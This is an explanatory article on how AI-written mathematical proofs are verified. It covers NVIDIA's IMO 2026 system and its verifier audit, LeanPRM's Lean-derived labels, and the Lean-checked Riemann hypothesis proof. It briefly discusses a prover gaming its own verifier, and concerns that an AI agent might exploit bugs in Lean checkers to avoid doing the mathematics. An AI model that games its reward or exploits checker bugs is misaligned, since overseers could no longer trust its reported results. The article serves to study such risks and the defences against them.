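The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* kept more of DeepSeek's design than QED-Nano did. NVIDIA started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, and trained two specialists from it, one on examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the other with reinforcement learning. The system used all three models in the contest.

To make the examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote proofs of some 15,900 difficult olympiad problems. It revised the unsuccessful ones up to three times, verified proofs on DeepSeek's three-point scale, and assessed its own verifications. After filtering, NVIDIA had 414,890 examples:

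| What the example teaches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 | 14% |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 | 16% |
| Verifying a proof | 236,360 | 57% |
| Judging an assessment (meta-verification) | 52,016 | 13% |

More than two thirds of the examples therefore involve judging proofs or judging assessments of proofs. NVIDIA kept every valid verification that gave a proof 0.5 or 1, but only a sample of those that gave 0, so that incorrect proofs wouldn't dominate the data as they had at one stage of Kong and colleagues' training.

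The other filters removed responses that were incomplete, badly formatted or too long, and none compared a verdict with a human mark. The specialist's training as a verifier thus depends on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgement, and that model accepted 29% of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' test.

For the second specialist, NVIDIA largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward but dropped the part for the prover's assessment of its own proof.

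The prover therefore no longer lost reward for admitting a flaw that the verifier missed, but it also learned nothing from problems on which every attempt failed. NVIDIA made such failures less likely by choosing 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra had solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by Speciale. NVIDIA didn't test the reward with and without the self-assessment term, so the effect on the prover's honesty is unknown.

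During this training, GPT-5.5 separately marked the model's proofs of 133 test problems, and its marks rose along with the reward. If the prover had only been learning tricks that fooled its own verifier, GPT-5.5, which comes from another company, would probably have caught some of them. It could still have missed flaws that both it and the verifier tend to overlook.

NVIDIA's experiments compare the three versions of the model, different rules for accepting a proof, and different amounts of search. They don't vary the source of the training labels, so the contest result shows what the whole system could do, but not whether DeepSeek's way of making labels was better than another.

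### How the system chose a proof

For each problem, the search worked as follows:

1. The three versions of the model write 384 proofs in total. Eight different prompts encourage different approaches, such as dividing the problem into lemmas or looking for counterexamples.
2. The two specialists judge every proof eight times each, without a reference solution.
3. If all 16 judgements give a proof a score of 1, the system accepts it and stops at the end of that round.
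4. Otherwise, the three versions revise up to 16 of the best proofs, using the criticisms from step 2. They write 192 revisions, and the search returns to step 2, for at most eight rounds.
5. All three versions mark each finalist 16 times on the IMO's seven-point scale, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

Using different versions to write the proofs worked better than taking more attempts from one version. On 30 development problems, the best first-round proofs from 128 attempts per problem by the reinforcement-learning specialist earned 135 of 210 points. Doubling its attempts raised the score to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the other specialist instead raised it to 159, because each specialist could solve problems that the other couldn't. This also used slightly fewer tokens than the doubling.

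### What 16 unanimous checks let through

NVIDIA audited the acceptance rule on 300 proofs from its development run: all 25 that the system had accepted and 275 that it had not, chosen to cover the full range of verifier scores. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 set the true marks. When their marks were within two points of each other, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, all three graded the proof again after seeing the first assessments, and the lowest new mark counted. Only a proof with 7 points counted as correct.

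The published rates imply that the jury found 123 proofs correct and 177 incorrect. Converted into counts, the rules compare like this:

| Who judged | Full scores needed | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Incorrect proofs accepted (of 177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Specialist trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 |
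| General model and the specialist trained on examples | 16 of 16 | 30 | 6 |
| Both specialists (the rule used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

The contest rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs in the audit and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Allowing two of the 16 judgements to fall short would have changed these rates to 17.0% and 59.4%, accepting 27 more correct proofs and 28 more incorrect ones. NVIDIA selected many difficult, high-scoring proofs for the audit, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but don't describe the system's proofs in general.

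Such a high rate of false rejects is tolerable in a search because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better. A false accept does more damage because it ends the search with a wrong proof.

The contest rule would be a poor way to label training data. It would deny the top label to 100 of the 123 correct proofs, and training on those labels would teach the next verifier to object to correct proofs. Although the contest panel was the most reliable for ending a search, it would also have given a prover a weaker signal on these proofs than the general model alone. The difference t − f, used earlier to measure how much a prover can learn from a verifier's verdicts, is 0.18 for the contest rule and 0.46 for the general model.

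The two specialists worked well together because they usually accepted different incorrect proofs. The specialist trained on examples accepted eight incorrect proofs. The other specialist rejected six of those eight and a smaller share of the correct proofs, 15 of 38.

The general model was much less useful as a second judge. It rejected two of the same eight incorrect proofs (25%) and eight of the 38 correct ones (21%). If its mistakes had been unrelated to the specialist's, it would have rejected five or six of the eight. Evidently, it tended to accept the same incorrect proofs that the specialist accepted.

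NVIDIA didn't test why the specialists' errors differed. One was trained on another company's verdicts and the other with rewards for its own proofs, so they may have learned to check proofs differently. Eight proofs are also too few to measure the effect precisely.

The two incorrect proofs that passed show the limits of adding more judges. One lost a single point for a small logical formality. The other got 0 from the jury because it assumed a symmetry that didn't exist, and a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. Each of the three versions of the model judged each proof eight times and gave it full marks every time. The second proof seems to be a clear case of a blind spot, and no rule for combining its 24 judgements could have caught it without rejecting every proof.

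In another NVIDIA experiment, each version of the model ran a search alone, as the only judge, and accepted a proof only after at least 60 judgements, all with a score of 1. The general model accepted proofs for 23 problems, but the jury gave them only 145 of a possible 161 points. The specialist trained on examples accepted proofs for 21 problems, and all of them got full marks. Requiring many unanimous judgements can therefore work well if the verifier is strict, but a lenient verifier may miss the same flaw every time.

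All these figures depend on the jury being right. Its members came from three other companies, which makes them a better standard than NVIDIA's own models. However, the IMO soon provided some evidence that they could err in the same direction.

### Thirty points from the official graders

The system entered IMO 2026 officially and worked without a formal prover, other tools or internet access. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the minimum for a gold medal.

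| Problem | Official points | GPU-hours before the submitted proof was ready | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor, here an NVIDIA GB200. The run generated about 2.3 billion tokens, 707 million of them before the six submitted proofs were ready. The four proofs that earned full marks had passed the final selection within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. The search used the rest of the 4.5 hours mainly on problems 3 and 6 but found no better proof of either.

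During the contest, the system's own verifier scores corresponded to about 32 points. NVIDIA later had its jury of outside models grade the proofs, and the result was also about 32. The official total was 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, which together received about 4 points in both estimates and 2 from the official graders. The other four problems received full marks.

NVIDIA attributes the difference to a blind spot that the models share, but the marking scheme may be another explanation. Official coordinators decide in advance how much each partial result is worth, and an attractive idea without the decisive step often earns very little. The models had no such scheme, so they could have recognized that both proofs were incomplete and still scored them too high.

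The acceptance rule seems to have worked. The searches for problems 3 and 6 continued until time ran out, so no proof of either had passed all 16 checks. A proof did pass for each of the other four problems, and all four earned full marks. That is encouraging, but four proofs are a small sample. Even if one in five accepted proofs were flawed, there would be about a 41% chance that all four were sound.

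NVIDIA left the search for problem 6 running after the contest, which used another 890 GPU-hours. After nearly eight and a half hours, the search produced a proof that independent mathematicians, who didn't have the official marking scheme, gave 4 points out of 7. The verifier rated this proof higher than the submitted one but correctly did not accept it.

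## Research-level proofs and formal proof checkers

Thousands of people can grade an olympiad proof, but only a few specialists may be able to grade a proof from current research. Expert labels for research proofs are therefore scarcer, and mistakes in them are less likely to be noticed.

### Ten lemmas that no model had seen

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians from universities such as Harvard, Yale and Stanford set AI systems a challenge called First Proof. The task was to prove ten lemmas (small technical results used to prove larger ones) in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Nobody had published the solutions, so no model could have memorized them, and the organizers kept their own solutions encrypted until 13 February.

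The Sociable reports that in the organizers' tests, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but expert reviewers found only two of them correct. At that success rate, the earlier calculation from Kong and colleagues' figures implies that most of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepts would be flawed.

OpenAI also spent a week attempting the problems, and its chief scientist said the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Mathematicians worked alongside the models, although the rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas. The company gave two lists of likely successes, both based on expert feedback. One list contained problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and the other left out problem 2, so the two lists would give a verifier conflicting training labels for that problem. Mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the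 six solutions.

First Proof released AI-written proofs and expert referee reports for a second batch of problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) turned these into a test for verifiers, with 16 proofs in which the experts had marked 24 errors.

### Cutting a proof into separate claims

They built the test to evaluate a way of checking long proofs that doesn't require Lean. The method borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps the ordinary language:

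1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and its argument, and names the other modules it relies on. Modules may not rely on each other in a circle. The model can also compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call. It assumes that the modules named there are correct, but checks that the argument meets their premises before using their conclusions.
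3. A further call collects the objections and decides, at a chosen level of strictness, whether they sink the proof.
4. The whole procedure runs several times under the unanimity rule.

In the flawed proof about primes, the last module would contain the claim that if 4 and 6 both divide a number N, then 24 divides N. The counterexample N = 12 is much easier to find without the surrounding argument about primes.

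Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a model's proof for problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. One lemma shows that a set S can't contain both a nonzero number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader who remembers the earlier lemma only roughly could easily miss the change, but the block verifier had access to the exact wording and rejected the step.

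The method should help most with long proofs, because language models tend to do worse as their input grows. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if every module is short and relies on few others, the length of each call stays bounded and the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of modules.

The results fit that expectation. On the olympiad-level solutions in Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier and eight runs, the method found about 90% of the wrong steps, which was no better than reading the whole proof directly, but it raised fewer false objections. On 100 arXiv research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, it found significantly more of the errors than direct reading and again raised fewer objections that matched no known error. On the First Proof test, it found more errors than direct reading at every level of precision.

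The arXiv test can't measure how often the method would pass a sound paper, since every paper in it has an error. It also covers only errors that somebody noticed and disclosed. Some objections counted as false may point to real errors that the authors never found, so the method's true precision could be higher than measured.

The rewriting step can also introduce or hide errors. If the model silently replaces 4 and 6 with 3 and 8 while rewriting the proof about primes, every module passes even though the original proof is wrong. The comparison in step 1 is meant to prevent this, but another language model does the comparison, and it can also make mistakes.

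### What a Lean proof certifies

Translation into Lean has a similar weakness. Suppose someone formalizes "24 divides p² − 1" as "there is a real number k with p² − 1 = 24k". Lean will accept the one-line proof k = (p² − 1)/24, which works for every p, prime or not. The kernel checks this proof correctly, but the formal statement doesn't express divisibility.

If the formal statement is right, a formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong because the two can use different arguments. For example, a formal proof can get 24 by multiplying 3 by 8 while the written proof multiplies 4 by 6. To certify the written proof, someone has to check that it matches the formal proof step by step.

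A failed translation is even harder to interpret. Lean may reject the repaired proof because the proof has a real gap, because the translator misquoted a library lemma, or because an automatic tactic couldn't finish a routine calculation. A developer who labels every rejected proof as flawed will train the verifier to reject correct proofs.

Some tasks avoid the problem because, unlike mathematical papers, they come with their premises already translated into formal logic. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles that state their premises in both ordinary language and formal logic, so a solver can check each step. For example, the solver can reject the inference that Alex has no access because he isn't a manager when he has access as an engineer.

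### Lean labels for an informal verifier

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to make training labels for a verifier that reads only ordinary language. They began with about 17,800 theorem statements, mostly competition-style problems, that other projects had put into Lean. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps and paired every sentence with its Lean code.

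The researchers didn't show the model Lean's response, because it would then have repaired its mistakes or given up, and they wanted the mistakes. Lean then checked the code in order. The steps before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it were labeled "incorrect". In the flawed proof about primes, only the last step would be labeled "incorrect".

A second model call could repair a syntax error once, and it classified the remaining failures as mathematical or formal. When a proof compiled, it also checked that the sentences had the same meaning as the code.

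To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of 99 proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

A second audit covered individual steps on which Lean had failed, 30 from each of six types of failure. For the formal types, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, Opus 5 judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps in each type to be sound. The researchers therefore dropped all proofs with formal failures, more than a third of those labelled incorrect. They kept 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation.

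Many wrong labels probably remain. The audit also covered the two most common mathematical types of failure, which account for about half of the incorrect proofs kept. Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 steps of each type to be sound. If that rate held for all types, about 1,800 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs would have a sound step labelled as their first error. Opus 5 may have overlooked some real errors, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that most of the steps it judged sound were correct and had faulty Lean code.

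In LeanPRM, a kernel-checked proof supports each "good" label, so the doubtful labels are the "bad" ones. DeepSeek's automatic labels have the opposite problem, since the main danger there is that a flawed proof gets a label of 1. A verifier trained on LeanPRM's labels is therefore more likely to become too strict than too lenient, and the experiments with faulty rewards suggest that excessive strictness is less harmful.

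The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these labels with GRPO. They compared it with the same model after equally many updates on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that people had assigned to solutions of short problems:

| Verifier | LeanPRM's own test | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
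| Trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

The first column gives the percentage of proofs on which the verifier labelled every step correctly. For Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad proofs with human grades, each figure is the simple average of the verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. For ProcessBench, it is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

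The untrained model did worse than guessing on Hard2Verify, probably because responses in the wrong format counted as errors. Part of the improvement from training may therefore be better formatting. The model trained on human labels had also learned the format, so the Lean-trained model's 9.7-point lead over it is better evidence that the model learned something about proofs from Lean's labels. The most encouraging result here is that these labels helped on proofs written without any Lean code. The Lean-trained model was also better at picking sound proofs of 30 olympiad problems, where the model trained on human labels stayed close to chance.

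LeanPRM's small verifier beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 5 by 3 points on LeanPRM's own test but trailed it by 14 points on IMO-GradingBench. The verifier had learned in training to label proofs the way LeanPRM's automated procedure does, including its errors. Four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM's test. Having a person read those 26 proofs would show whether the models are making the same mistake or the labels are wrong.

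None of the tests is at research level, and none uses a prover trained against the new verifier. The method also requires theorem statements that are already in Lean. Still, it gives DeepSeek's cycle a source of correct labels that doesn't depend on the verifier's own output. The cycle lacked such a source in its last rounds.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Readers have only the written argument for the other 400 or so. By 12 November, three of those had been withdrawn because of a sign error.

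Three retractions in 400 papers may understate the error rate, because a mistake leads to a retraction only if a reader finds it, and not all 400 may have been read carefully. The three retracted papers would make a useful small test for informal verifiers, which could check them without being told what was wrong.

The manuscripts with Lean code aren't all certain to be correct either. Xena warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before it counts as evidence, and that in many cases, including this release, nobody had yet run them systematically. "Some Lean code" may also cover a lemma but not the main theorem.

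In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians responded to the release with enthusiasm and concern. They write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, formally and informally. But they oppose formalizing everything as fast as possible, because they expect a poorly done effort to cause lasting damage.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is that the Riemann zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

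The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They had checked four things, each of which rules out a different way for a Lean proof to mislead:

- **The formal statement is the right one.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.
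- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Somewhere in 17 million lines, a familiar name could have acquired a new meaning. Volunteers put the original statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly that.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. They ran on an exported copy that couldn't execute any malicious code hidden in the source.

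*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers as AI models became good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unasked, but he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

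Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Anyone would need far longer to read the code. He also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption was slipped in as an axiom.

The size of the code is a poor measure of the difficulty of the argument. Techno-Science (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readability and one of about 76,000, which is less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the 76,000-line version with several tools and found no errors. Alpöge said on 23 November that the 250,000-page figure some press reports give for a written proof was a joke.

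Human understanding of the proof is much less advanced. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein has used three AI systems to write an account of the ideas, but its 265-page second version still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

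Lean's check doesn't cover that 265-page account. A mistake in it would leave the theorem true but mislead anyone who tried to learn the proof from it, so the account still needs informal checking after Lean has verified the theorem.

The prize is a separate matter again. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the problem, and its rules require a suitable publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but awards nothing. It says the principles behind the rules concern correctness and also the acceptance that comes from understanding. Asked about the prize, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said, "We haven't decided", as quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann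 hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

### Cost, coverage and the errors that remain

Until recently, the main argument against formal proof was the effort it required. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formalizing research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with AI. In August, Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents stated and proved the intermediate results. Nobody has to trust how the agents worded these results, because a misstated result can't help to prove the right goal.

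Individual mathematicians can now do something similar on a smaller scale. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how to verify one's own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

That is cheap for a paper but expensive for a training run, because a prover in training writes thousands of proofs, most of which nobody will look at again. Huang, Tang and colleagues found that informal checking can cost as little as a cent or two per olympiad proof. LeanPRM needed only two model calls per proof and a run of Lean, but it produced usable labels for only 60% of its theorems, which were already in Lean.

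Coverage has improved quickly too. A formal proof needs formal definitions of everything it mentions, and many definitions from algebraic geometry were missing. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the start-up Axiom Math has translated the Stacks Project, a standard reference in that field of some 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is around 2,000 lines per page, so people would find it hard to confirm that every definition matches the original. An informal verifier can already read a paper in any field, but the least familiar fields have few experts who can judge how often it is wrong.

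Informal checks, however many, leave the flaws that the verifier consistently misses. After several independent kernels have checked a Lean proof, the main remaining risk is instead that the formal statement isn't the intended one. Experts can check this for a famous conjecture by reading one short statement and its definitions, but they can't do so for a million automatically translated training problems. A language model has to judge those translations, and it can also consistently miss some kinds of errors.
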